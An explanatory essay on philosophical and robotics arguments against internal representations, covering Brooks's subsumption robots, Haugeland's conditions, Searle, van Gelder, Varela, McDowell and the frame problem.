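# Arguments against internal representations: Brooks, Searle, van Gelder, Varela and McDowell

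## What an internal representation is, and what it means to deny one

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else and guides the system's behaviour because it stands for that thing. A memory of where the car is parked is a familiar candidate. Most of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists, explains intelligent behaviour by states of this kind. From the late 1980s, several thinkers attacked this kind of explanation. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT; John Searle taught philosophy at Berkeley; Tim van Gelder, also a philosopher, took his models from the mathematics of dynamical systems; Francisco Varela was a Chilean biologist; John McDowell is a philosopher at Pittsburgh. The label "anti-representationalism" fits all five only loosely and obscures the differences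 between their objections. Searle and McDowell, for example, do not doubt that people have thoughts about the world.

### Vehicle, content and error

Suppose a road map shows a bridge crossing a river north of a town. The paper and ink are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The *content* is that a bridge crosses the river there, and it determines when the map is correct. If a flood carried the bridge away, the ink and the content would stay the same, but the map would now *misrepresent* the river because its content would be false. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes representations in general as having the same two sides. They are physical, and so can cause things, and they have meaning. The essay *Teleosemantics* explains meaning in terms of truth conditions, which divide the ways the world might be into those that make a representation true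 and those that do not. Maps also have truth conditions, but very detailed ones, since a single sheet covers hundreds of roads and distances.

Error matters because it rules out the simplest theory of representation, on which an effect represents its cause, as smoke represents fire. On that theory, it is hard to see how an effect could ever be wrong about whatever caused it. Every speck of dust would also represent something, as The Brains Blog's *representing plants* (2017) points out. A better theory appeals to function. A doorbell has the function of ringing when someone presses the button, so when a short circuit sets it off with nobody at the door, it misrepresents the button as pressed. The same post raises a difficulty for this theory too. A sink valve has the function of opening when someone turns the knob, but few people would say that an open valve represents a turned knob.

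Having a function may not be enough to make a state a representation. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, turned this worry into a general demand, the "job description challenge", that anyone who posits a representation must explain how the physical state serves as one. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the demand with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Once the physiologist has described the nephrons and the hormones, using the term "representation" adds nothing to the explanation. In Morgan's account, a state that meets the challenge is about something, can misrepresent it, and has effects that depend on what it is about. For example, whether someone says hello to a man can depend on whether they take him for a friend or an enemy.

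### Why psychologists went back to inner states

The behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, held that talk of inner mental states explained nothing. Morgan credits the computer with dislodging that attitude. A symbol in a computer's memory is a physical state that causes the machine's next steps, but it also stands for something, such as a salary. A wholly mechanical explanation could therefore include an inner state with a meaning. The new states were *subpersonal*, meaning that they belonged to the parts and processes inside a person and were out of reach of introspection, unlike the states that earlier psychologists had tried to observe by looking inward. Ramsey judges that since behaviourism collapsed in the 1950s, no other theoretical notion has been as central to the sciences of the mind as representation.

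Researchers then divided over what form the representations take. The symbolic, or classical, school holds that thinking is the manipulation of discrete symbols according to rules. A symbolic program with information about the bridge contains an *explicit representation* of it, a separate token that the program can store, copy and look up. The connectionists, whose work grew rapidly in the 1980s, built networks of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with training. In such a network, the bridge might correspond to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns, so the network need not contain a separate token for the bridge.

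Almost nobody took this to mean that the networks lacked representations. Ramsey, who was involved in the new movement as a graduate student at San Diego in the mid-1980s, kept asking how the nodes and connections functioned as representations. The usual reply was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?" His opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, notes that theories that differ enormously from the symbolic ones still have inner structures that stand for things. The difference in form may also be smaller than it looks. Morgan observes that an ordinary computer can scatter a symbol across its memory, and that the pieces amount to one definite symbol only because of how the processor reads them.

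An argument against stored symbols therefore does not by itself rule out representations. Morgan complains that critics in robotics and dynamical systems theory often targeted symbolic representations and never said what, in general, makes something a representation, which leaves it unclear how much their arguments rule out.

### Haugeland's three conditions

The philosopher John Haugeland did give general conditions, in an essay of 1991. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio adopted them in "Doing without Representing?" (1994), the best-known early reply to the critics. As Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reports their version, a system is representational when:

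1. it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it;
2. it does this by having something else stand in for the missing thing;
3. the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

A scheme, roughly, is a systematic way of pairing stand-ins with things, so that a different stand-in would have stood for a correspondingly different thing. (Haugeland's own vocabulary can mislead here. In a footnote of 1997, which appears in the discussion under The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, he explains that by "content" he means in this essay the object itself, as the representation presents it, and admits that the usage is not standard. The usual sense, the one in the map example, is the one to keep.)

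A navigator with a chart meets all three conditions. The harbour lies below the horizon, so no information from it reaches the ship. A mark on the chart stands in for the harbour, and the navigator sets a course by it. The mark also belongs to a scheme, because scale and compass bearing give every other point on the chart a meaning too. A mark printed an inch further east would have placed the harbour some miles further east. The chart can also be wrong, for instance if a sandbank has moved since the survey. It is still a representation when the coast comes into view. Morgan remarks that people normally use maps together with landmarks, which is consistent with Haugeland's condition, since it requires only that the thing represented not be *reliably* present.

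A plant that turns with the sun is supposed to be the contrasting case, and Haugeland used it himself. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Brains Blog, he says that such plants need not represent the sun's position, because the sun can guide the tracking directly. That seems right during the day, when light falls on the plant, growth speeds up on one side and the stem bends. Nothing has to stand in for the sun while it is shining on the leaves.

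The trouble is what some plants do after dark. Morgan cites *Lavatera cretica*, a mallow that turns its leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Sunflowers do something similar. *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers* (Brooks, Atamian and Harmer, 2023; this Brooks is not the roboticist) describes how the east side of the stem grows more by day and the west side more by night, so that the plant faces east again before dawn. When experimenters move sunflowers from the field to a room with a fixed overhead light, the stems keep swinging east and west for several days. This points to the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about twenty-four hours that daylight keeps synchronised with the sun.

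At night, then, the plant does coordinate its behaviour with something absent, and the clock is a plausible candidate for the stand-in. It is much less clear whether the clock belongs to a scheme. Its phases correspond in order to the times of day, which is somewhat systematic, but far less so than a chart. The third condition doesn't help to decide because, as Facchin objects, it is circular, defining representation in terms of a "representational" scheme.

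Morgan is willing to call the plant's clock a representation. Its cycle mirrors the cycle of day and night, daylight maintains the match, and the plant's behaviour succeeds because of the match. He contrasts the clock with that of a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years. The fish still has an internal rhythm, with a period of 47 hours, that helps to regulate its metabolism, but there is no outside cycle for the rhythm to stand for. Morgan denies, however, that the plant's clock is a *mental* representation, of the kind used in remembering or planning. The Brains Blog's post on plants rejects even the weaker description. It grants that something inside the leaves influences the movement, but argues that feedback loops between leaf and environment explain the movement well enough without the claim that the inner elements depict where the sun will be.

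Sunflower stems keep moving under a fixed lamp, so a loop through the environment cannot be the whole explanation, and the plant must have an internal clock. But an inner cause is not necessarily a representation. The argument for calling the clock a representation is that referring to the sun explains why a clock of roughly 24 hours helps the plant when a 47-hour one would not, and what has gone wrong when a clock out of step turns the leaves the wrong way. The argument against is that the plant's chemistry explains each movement as it happens. Much of the dispute about brains and robots is between these same two kinds of argument.

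### Four ways to deny a representation

A chart also has a reader, whereas the brain's states do not. Putting a small reader inside the head only moves the problem, since that reader would need its own representations. Ramsey shows how to do without a reader by imagining driverless toy cars that must get through an S-shaped bend. One car has rods that turn the wheels away from the wall when the wall pushes them in. Another has a groove with the same S shape as the bend, and as the car moves forward, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the front wheels to match. Ramsey counts the groove as a genuine stand-in for the road. He regards states that merely respond to a stimulus and pass the effect on, as the rods do, as relays.

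Someone who denies that the grooved car contains a representation could mean at least four things.

One way to deny internal representations is to say that there are no such states. The car contains a slot and a rudder, and neither represents anything about the road. Applied to minds, the claim is that nothing inside a thinking creature stands for anything.

**The states exist but explain nothing.** The groove does match the bend, but the slot pushing on the rudder accounts for every turn of the wheels, and saying that the groove stands for the road adds nothing. Facchin, himself an anti-representationalist, separates this claim about explanations from the previous one about what exists, and takes the most thoroughgoing critics to hold both. Ramsey makes a related charge against connectionism and much of neuroscience. He argues that the states those theories describe are real and have effects,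 but that they only act as relays, even though the theories call them representations. He does not extend the charge to symbolic theories, and he leaves the question of whether brains use representations to experiment. Morgan replies that Ramsey has no principled way to separate relays from representations. A dashboard's oil light distinguishes fewer conditions than its fuel gauge, but it is just as much a measuring instrument. If Morgan is right, representations are common and easy to come by, and finding one is very weak evidence of a mind.

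**The states exist but are not explicit or central.** A car might have a groove for one awkward bend and rely on its rods, its tyres and the slope of the track for the rest of the course. The car would then contain a representation, but no stored description of the route that a planning component uses before each move.

**The states have content only for an interpreter, or only "as if".** The groove is a map of the bend to a person who has seen both, but in the car it is just a slot. Such content is *observer-relative*, meaning that a thing has it only because someone uses or interprets the thing in a certain way. A milder version holds that describing the car as if the groove informed it about the road is useful, perhaps indispensable, as long as nobody takes the description literally.

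Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another. A robot that crosses a cluttered room without a stored map supports the view that explicit representations are not central, but does not settle whether its sensors and circuits represent anything. One uncontroversial inner stand-in would refute the claim that there are none, but would be consistent with the view that they are marginal. A neuroscientist could find map-like patterns all over the brain without persuading a philosopher who thinks that the patterns are maps only to the neuroscientist.

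Facchin distinguishes *public* representations, such as utterances and stop signs, from *mental* ones, which are the beliefs and desires that people know in themselves, and *cognitive* ones, which are the subpersonal states that scientists posit to explain behaviour. He knows of no anti-representationalist who denies the public kind. The dispute is mostly about the cognitive kind, which a writer can reject while still fully accepting that people have beliefs.

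The five positions look less alike once these distinctions are made. Brooks claims that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit representations gathered into a central model of the world. Van Gelder argues that a steam engine's governor contains no representations, because describing its parts as representations explains nothing about how it works, and he offers the governor as a possible model for cognition. Varela comes nearest to denying representations outright. He rejects inner states that recover the features of a ready-made world, but he accepts a weak sense of "representation" that covers anything one can interpret as being about something. Searle argues that the symbols in a computational account of the brain are symbols only relative to an observer, while a person's beliefs and desires have their content whether or not anyone interprets them. McDowell holds that the parts of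 an animal carry content only in an "as if" sense, while the animal itself really perceives its surroundings.

Facchin lists van Gelder among those who think that no cognitive process involves representations. The governor alone cannot support a claim that strong, because van Gelder presents the likeness between governor and mind as a hypothesis for cognitive science to test.

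## Brooks's robots and the bottleneck argument

Rodney Brooks reached his view of representation by building mobile robots, which he had done since late 1984. He mainly criticized the way engineers had designed earlier robots, the best known of which was Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. Shakey moved through a few specially prepared rooms, steering around large painted blocks or pushing them to places that someone had requested by teletype. A camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which converted them into logical sentences and added these to a stored description of the rooms. A planning program used the description to work out a sequence of actions, which the robot then carried out.

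Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls this design *sense-model-plan-act*. The design depends on the model because, once the robot has one, the planner "could ignore the actual world" and work on the model instead.

### One description for everything

Brooks's complaints about this design amount to an argument about a bottleneck, although the word comes from a critic, the San Diego cognitive scientist David Kirsh. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) summarises Brooks's case against symbols for individual things and their properties, including the claim that computing with such symbols is nearly always complex, frail and "prone to bottlenecks". Brooks uses the word in *Intelligence Without Reason* only in a passage on computer hardware.

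If a robot senses, models, plans and acts in sequence, a sensor reading can change what it does only by first changing its central description. That description is slow to build. Brooks reports that Shakey and two similar robots, one at Stanford and one in Toulouse, moved excruciatingly slowly even with the most powerful computers available, and that much of the computing time went into perception and the model. By the time a plan is ready, the room may have changed. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had someone secretly move a block during a run, and the robot did not register the move as it happened. At best, it came across the block later in its new place. Deciding which parts of a stored description to revise after a change is a further difficulty, known as the frame problem. Finally, since every later stage works from the same description, a mistake in it spreads to all of them. The Stanford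 robot lost track of its own position because the shadows in its images moved with the sun during its long runs. A robot in a changing place therefore needs many short routes from sensing to movement instead of a single route through a complete model.

Brooks thought the problem was more fundamental than slow computers, although he had heard for years that faster ones would reduce the delay. Shakey's rooms had evenly coloured walls with dark rubber baseboards, careful lighting, and blocks with a different colour on each face, which made edges easy to find. In 1991 no vision program could extract a comparable description from an ordinary office, and Brooks did not believe that one ever would.

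This is an objection to complete models, which not all supporters of the symbolic approach wanted. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who had helped to found that approach, defended it two years later in *Situated Action* (1993). They expect a program's representation of a real scene to be highly incomplete and possibly wrong, and they allow a symbolic system to switch constantly between perceiving, thinking and acting. The bottleneck argument has much less force against such a design. Even Shakey did not fully fit the design Brooks attacked, since it carried out the single steps of a plan in fairly tight loops with a bump sensor and *odometry*, the estimation of position from the turning of the wheels.

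Better evidence comes from a project in which engineers tried both methods on the same task. In the early 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle to drive itself along a paved road in daylight. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and used it to plan a path, steering and speed. According to Brooks, they produced "ludicrously wrong results" even under strong assumptions about the road. Teams at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University then gave up the model. Their new programs found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully.

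That is a limited success for Brooks's side, because the engineers dropped the three-dimensional reconstruction but kept an inner state that stood for the road. The new programs still had to mark a region of the image as road. The steering depended on this marking, which could be wrong, for instance if a muddy verge looked like tarmac.

### Allen, layer by layer

Brooks's alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, divides a control system by behaviour instead of by processing stage. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour on its own. The builders test one layer in a real environment until it works, then add another on top, leaving the first in place.

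The first robot of this kind was Allen, which Brooks describes in his paper "Intelligence without Representation" (written in 1986 and 1987, published in 1991). Allen had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse, and took a reading from each every second. A cable connected it to a separate computer that simulated its control network.

The network consists of *finite state machines*. Each one is always in one of a fixed number of states, and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines send each other fixed-length messages along wires. A message is only a small number, and its meaning depends on how the designer built the machines at either end. A new message overwrites the previous one even if the receiving machine never used it.

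Allen had three layers of these machines:

- *Avoid* keeps the robot away from obstacles, including moving ones.
- *Wander* generates a random heading every ten seconds or so.
- *Explore* looks for distant open places and sends the robot towards them.

A higher layer influences a lower one by tapping into its wires. It can *inhibit* a wire, briefly blocking the messages on it, or *suppress* it, briefly replacing those messages with its own. In a later version, described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990), either effect lasts for two ticks of a clock that ticked every 0.04 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops or breaks down, the lower layer's own messages get through again.

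Suppose Allen is crossing a room towards an open space and a person steps in front of it. Within about a second the sonars fire again and measure a short distance ahead. The sonar machine sends all twelve distances, arranged by direction, to two other machines at the same time. One of them checks only whether something is close and straight ahead. If so, it sends a halt message to the machine that drives the wheels forward, and Allen stops.

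The other machine treats each echo as a push away from whatever returned it, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. A person half a metre away therefore produces a push sixteen times as strong as a wall two metres away. The machine adds the pushes together, and the second layer adds a pull toward the heading set by the explore layer. The sum points somewhere to the side of the person, and Allen turns and moves that way. The explore layer uses odometry to track how far the robot has strayed and sends down corrected headings. If the person walks on, the next set of readings no longer includes that push, and Allen turns back toward the explore layer's heading.

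The network never classifies the obstacle as a person or enters it in a description of the room. The robot halts without waiting for the explore layer. This is what Brooks means by using the world as its own model. The world, he says, is always exactly up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need to keep a copy. The method also needs little hardware. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry ran three such layers on a single chip of 256 logic gates, with wires that carried one bit each.

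Jonathan Connell's robot Herbert, which collected empty soda cans, went further. Connell let no part of it keep information for longer than three seconds and allowed no messages between its behaviours. A laser system drove Herbert until its arm was in line with a can, but sent nothing to the arm. The arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Herbert found its way home by following rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound. The gap between its fingers determined whether the outward or the homeward rules applied, so it did not need to remember that it had found a can.

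Brooks reports more than a hundred successful pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one run in which Herbert did the whole task from start to finish. He also warns that Herbert appeared to people watching to be planning paths and building a map, when it was doing neither.

### From a wandering robot to human intelligence

In "Intelligence without Representation," Brooks concludes from this work that in very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and it is better to use the world itself. He then hypothesizes that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of *any* intelligent system. Allen and Herbert are good evidence for the conclusion, but the hypothesis needs more support because people can do a great deal that Allen could not.

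Brooks also argues from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while people in roughly their present form have existed for only 2.5 million years and writing for less than 5,000. Brooks infers that moving about and sensing a changing world must be the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once those abilities exist. But the time these abilities took to evolve is not evidence about how they work. Animal perception would have just as long a history if it had used representations from the beginning.

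Brooks considers the rival explanation that evolution sped up because it had finally produced symbols. He answers that symbol-based robots had performed worse than his own. But he acknowledges in a footnote that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's, so the two robots' performance is not directly comparable. Shakey could push a particular block to a particular spot on request, which Allen could not have done, but it could not have dodged a crowd.

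He also cites a patient known as TOB, who lost much of his knowledge of living things in old age. When shown a picture of a dolphin, TOB could talk about its habitat and the American military's use of dolphins, but when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. Brooks takes this and similar cases to show that people do not keep their knowledge in one central store. They may well show that, but on his own account they suggest that the brain holds knowledge in several places, so they give no reason to doubt that it represents dolphins.

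Kirsh's reply, in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's paper, challenges the step from insects to people. He grants that some tasks require much perception but little thought. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, can let the shapes of the pieces and the half-finished picture guide nearly every move. But he disputes the claim, which he attributes to Brooks and his colleagues, that 97% of human activity works without concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise what several things have in common and to combine that idea freely with others. Anyone with the concept *red*, for instance, can consider that the paint might have been red too. People use concepts all the time when they take advice, leave themselves reminders and imagine how something might go.

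Kirsh also answers the charge that computing with concepts is slow. He argues that a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. Concepts of some kind must be involved, although nobody knew how, so computing with them can be fast. If that is right, the delays in Shakey came from the way its designers used representations, and a different design might avoid those delays. Clark and Toribio later asked which tasks need representations, using cases that depend on things the agent cannot currently sense.

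Brooks believed that his approach would eventually cover human intelligence without a reasoning system on top, but he called this "an empirical question". He said that nobody could yet tell whether his approach would scale up, or whether symbolic AI would.

### Does Allen contain representations?

Brooks's descriptions of his robot Allen make the title "Intelligence without Representation" puzzling. In that paper, the sonar machine produces an "instantaneous map", and one machine in the explore layer plans a path. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks writes that "the internal representation used was that every sonar return represented a repulsive force".

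The map of twelve distances is a borderline case under Haugeland's conditions. It belongs to a scheme, because a different number in the same place would have stood for a different distance. It can also be wrong, since a smooth wall may deflect the pulse so that no echo comes back, and the reading then indicates open space. But the obstacle is present to the sonar, as the sun is to the sunflower by day, so the map doesn't have to stand in for anything absent. The explore layer is a better candidate, because during a detour it uses odometry and a heading it fixed earlier to get the robot to a place the sonars may no longer be detecting. If the wheels slipped, the estimate would be wrong and Allen would go the wrong way as a result.

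In "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks denies that such signals count as representations. He says, in a passage quoted in Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007), that the most one can say is that one process passes a number to another. He thinks these numbers differ too much from standard representations because they involve no variables and no rules to choose between. But this difference shows only that the numbers are not the kind of symbols Shakey used.

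Brooks's position was milder, or at least clearer, by *Intelligence Without Reason*. Readers had taken him to advocate no representation at all, a criticism he calls "invalid". He rejects the traditional schemes and the explicit representation of goals, but allows partial models of the world that suit a particular task. He says a robot may need to build and keep a map for some kinds of navigation.

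Maja Matarić's robot Toto had a map. As Toto followed the walls of an office, it detected landmarks such as corridors and assigned each new one a small group of finite state machines, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the group for that place. The excitation spread from group to group, adding up the length of the route, and reached the group for Toto's current position with a recommended direction. The machines that made up the map also did the planning, so no separate program read it.

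Toto's map meets all three of Haugeland's conditions, since its linked states match the layout of the office and guide the robot to places its sensors can't reach. Brooks presents Toto as proof that a robot can have plans, goals and expectations without central, symbolic or "manipulable" representations (ones a program can copy and rearrange). He can therefore still claim that a robot doesn't need central, explicit representations, but not that it needs no representations at all.

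Brooks's critics disagreed about how much was left of his original claim, largely because they used the key words differently. Kirsh points out that the robots are full of wires whose messages vary with edges, hand movements and other features of the surroundings. If that were enough for representation, Brooks would already have accepted representations. Kirsh thinks it more charitable to read him as objecting to *symbolic* representations, which a system can combine into larger ones, as words combine into sentences.

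Vera and Simon do not accept even that difference. They call a pattern a symbol if a system can compare it with other patterns and use it to access something else, whether a thing in the world or a movement. A stimulus can trigger a symbol that triggers an action without any planning. By this standard, they judge the systems that people usually cite against symbolic AI to be "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". Allen's halt message would probably count as a symbol, since an obstacle produces it and it acts on the wheels. But Brooks had questioned whether a robot needs anything like Shakey's description of its rooms, and a definition that includes the halt message does little to settle that.

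Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, reaches the opposite conclusion by a similar argument. A number in a conventional program looks like a representation, perhaps of a position in a room, because programmers read it as one, while the setting of a logic gate in Allen does not because nobody reads it. Müller argues that there is no difference for the machine, and that the programmers' reading plays no part in how it runs. If Brooks's robots contain no representations, then neither did Shakey. The difference is that Brooks's robots have no central controller.

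Müller leaves open whether a part can represent something simply because of its function, without anyone to interpret it. If a designed function is enough, as it seemed to be for the doorbell, then Allen's sonar readings and Shakey's sentences both represent, and if it is not enough, neither do. His comparison holds in both cases, because the main difference between the two robots is how their builders organised them.

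In "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks goes well beyond a claim about organisation. He distinguishes his networks from those of the connectionists, who hoped that distributed representations would arise in theirs by themselves. He says he had no such hope because representations are unnecessary and "appear only in the eye or mind of the observer". This seems plausible for Herbert, since people saw a map in its behaviour that was not there. But Toto counts against it, because Toto's map was a working part of the robot. If someone had cut the links between the landmarks in that map, Toto would have lost its way whether or not anyone was watching.

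### Robots after subsumption

Pure subsumption did not become the standard way to control a robot. Müller, drawing on a 2003 textbook, writes that it fails when a robot has to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, that it makes the robot's task hard to change, and that the interactions of many simple machines become hard to understand. Commercial robots of that period mostly used layers, but only the lowest layer reacted directly to the sensors.

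More recent robots often run on trained neural networks, which Brooks in 1991 considered inconvenient for machines with bodies. Some of these networks go straight from sensing to action. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs coded movements, with no separate stage that builds a map for a planner. In this it resembles Allen more than Shakey, but all its sensing passes through one large network, and it lacks the independent layers that were supposed to keep Allen safe when something failed.

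Other systems have brought back the world model in a learned form. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learns from video to predict how a scene will change. The version for robot arms predicts the results of many possible movements, and the controller picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The network makes these predictions in a compressed code it learned in training, rather than reconstructing the full scene. The controller also observes the scene again and replans after each movement, which addresses much of the old complaint that plans go out of date.

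Brooks still criticizes how others build robots. In his September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he argues that companies that train human-shaped robots on videos of people at work are leaving out touch, which skilled hands depend on. He adds that earlier successes in learning from raw data, such as speech recognition, relied on engineers who had already worked out how to prepare the signal. His complaint is now less about stored models than about the sensory information robots receive, which fits his 1990 advice that the trick was to sense the world "appropriately and often enough".

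## The frame problem: keeping a stored description of the world up to date

Whenever a robot like Shakey acts, part of its stored description goes out of date, and its program has to work out which part. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named this difficulty the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving in formal logic that a plan would achieve its goal, and the frame problem was an obstacle to such proofs. Philosophers later used the name for a much broader question: how can anything with many beliefs tell which of them an event bears on? The argument against representation rests on this broader question, although most of the technical progress concerns the narrower one.

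### Writing down what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that if someone looks up a friend's number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. Their premises included that the caller has a telephone and that the friend is at home. The proof failed because no premise guaranteed that these facts would still hold after the caller looked in the phone book, so they had to add that guarantee as a further premise.

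The number of such additions grows quickly. Suppose a household robot can perform 10 actions and its description of the world covers 20 properties, such as the position of a cup and the colour of a door. If each action changes two properties, then of the 200 pairs of an action and a property, the designer has to write 20 statements of change and 180 of non-change, such as the statement that painting the door does not move the cup. Logicians call the statements of non-change *frame axioms*. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms.

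One remedy McCarthy and Hayes proposed was to describe an action only by what it changes and assume that everything else stays the same. A single default rule then replaces the 180 frame axioms, and the list shrinks from 200 statements to 21.

The default has exceptions, though, and nobody can list them all in advance. Murray Shanahan points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* that moving an object does not normally change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. If a program has concluded that the object is still red, learning about the paint will not cancel that conclusion. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, assumes that a default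 has no more exceptions than the known facts require.

### The Yale shooting example

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, found a short example in which this assumption fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The program has two rules about actions: loading a gun makes it loaded, and firing a loaded gun kills the target. The default covers everything else, so the program should conclude that Fred dies.

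In the expected version of the story, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. After the loading, the default fails only once, when Fred stops being alive. In another version, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Here too the default fails only once, when the gun stops being loaded. Neither version contains an unnecessary exception, so circumscription permits both, and the program cannot conclude that Fred is dead. Circumscription treats all exceptions alike, although the shot explains Fred's death and nothing explains the unloading.

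One early repair was to prefer the version of events in which exceptions happen as late as possible. That gives the right answer about Fred, but a wrong one about a car that someone parks on Monday and finds missing on Wednesday. The program would infer, without evidence, that the car was stolen just before the owner returned.

More durable solutions tie every change to a cause. The logician Raymond Reiter wrote one formula for each property, covering all the ways in which a thing can gain or lose it:

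- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or the gun was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor firing it.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not firing a loaded gun at him.

Waiting neither unloads nor fires the gun, so the gun is still loaded when the shot comes, and Fred dies. The household robot would need 20 such formulas, one for each property. Shanahan's own solution works out what the known actions cause before it applies the default assumption that nothing else changes. This also rules out the gun becoming unloaded without a cause.

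A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. Shanahan considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved", but the solutions rely on a designer who has listed the possible causes of change. McCarthy and Hayes had already seen how hard it is to list them outside a toy example. When someone tries to phone a friend, the page with the friend's number might be missing from the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the telephone system might be out of order.

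### Knowing which beliefs to check

Even with a compact set of rules, a program with millions of stored facts cannot examine every fact each time it moves, so it still needs a way to apply the rules. Most symbolic programs change only the entries that an action directly concerns, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, the entry for the spoon's position is now false, but the robot has no reason to check it.

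Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but had not deduced that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has finished proving that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

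Dennett considered this a deep new problem about knowledge that AI had uncovered. Others thought philosophers were using the name for a different problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections to computational models of the mind "merely superficially related" to the original problem. He has a point, because Reiter's formulas specify what follows from an action but not which consequences are worth working out, so they would not have helped R2D1.

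The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this second task might defeat any computational theory of the mind. He called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In his view, anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant to anything else, just as a discovery in one science can upset a theory in another. On this view, a program cannot safely confine its search to a file on wagons. Fast retrieval does not help much, because a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins only after someone has thought to search for both.

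Fodor also attacked the default rule. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The claim that most actions leave most things unchanged is true only if someone has already chosen sensible properties to count, and in a symbolic program the designer makes that choice.

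Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, argued that relevance depends on context. The lecture notes *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) retell his example of someone betting on a horse race. Goldenrod growing beside the track normally does not affect who wins, but it does if a jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could write a rule for allergic jockeys, but the program would then need a further rule for when to consider allergies, and another for when that rule applied. The program could not avoid this by recognising the context, because to do that it would already have to pick out the relevant features of the situation. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer faces "a regress of contexts".

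### Does representation create the problem?

Dreyfus turned the regress into an argument against representation. People act on what is relevant, usually without effort. A system that stored neutral facts about the world and then had to select among them could not do this, because of the regress, so skilled people must not work that way. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus held that someone in a familiar situation is already involved in it and responds directly to what matters there. A person making tea reaches for the kettle without first dismissing the colour of the walls as irrelevant. On this view, the frame problem arises only if we assume that the mind works by representing the world.

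Brooks's robots, which sense the world again instead of consulting a stored description, seem to support this. Sensing again does remove part of the problem, since a robot that looks into the cup after every movement doesn't need to infer where the spoon has gone. R1, however, made its mistake before it moved. The bomb was in plain view, but R1 failed to predict that the bomb would come out with the wagon. Another look could have corrected the mistake only once the bomb was already following the robot. Looking also can't reveal a spoon in a closed drawer, or tell the caller whether a friend is still at home. Sensing again therefore confines the problem to tasks that depend on hidden or future facts, which include most planning.

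Even when everything is in view, a robot has to respond to some features and ignore others. Brooks had made that choice for Allen by wiring its sonars to its wheels, so that distances affected its movements and colours did not. Dreyfus pointed out that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", since they respond only to fixed features and not to a changing context.

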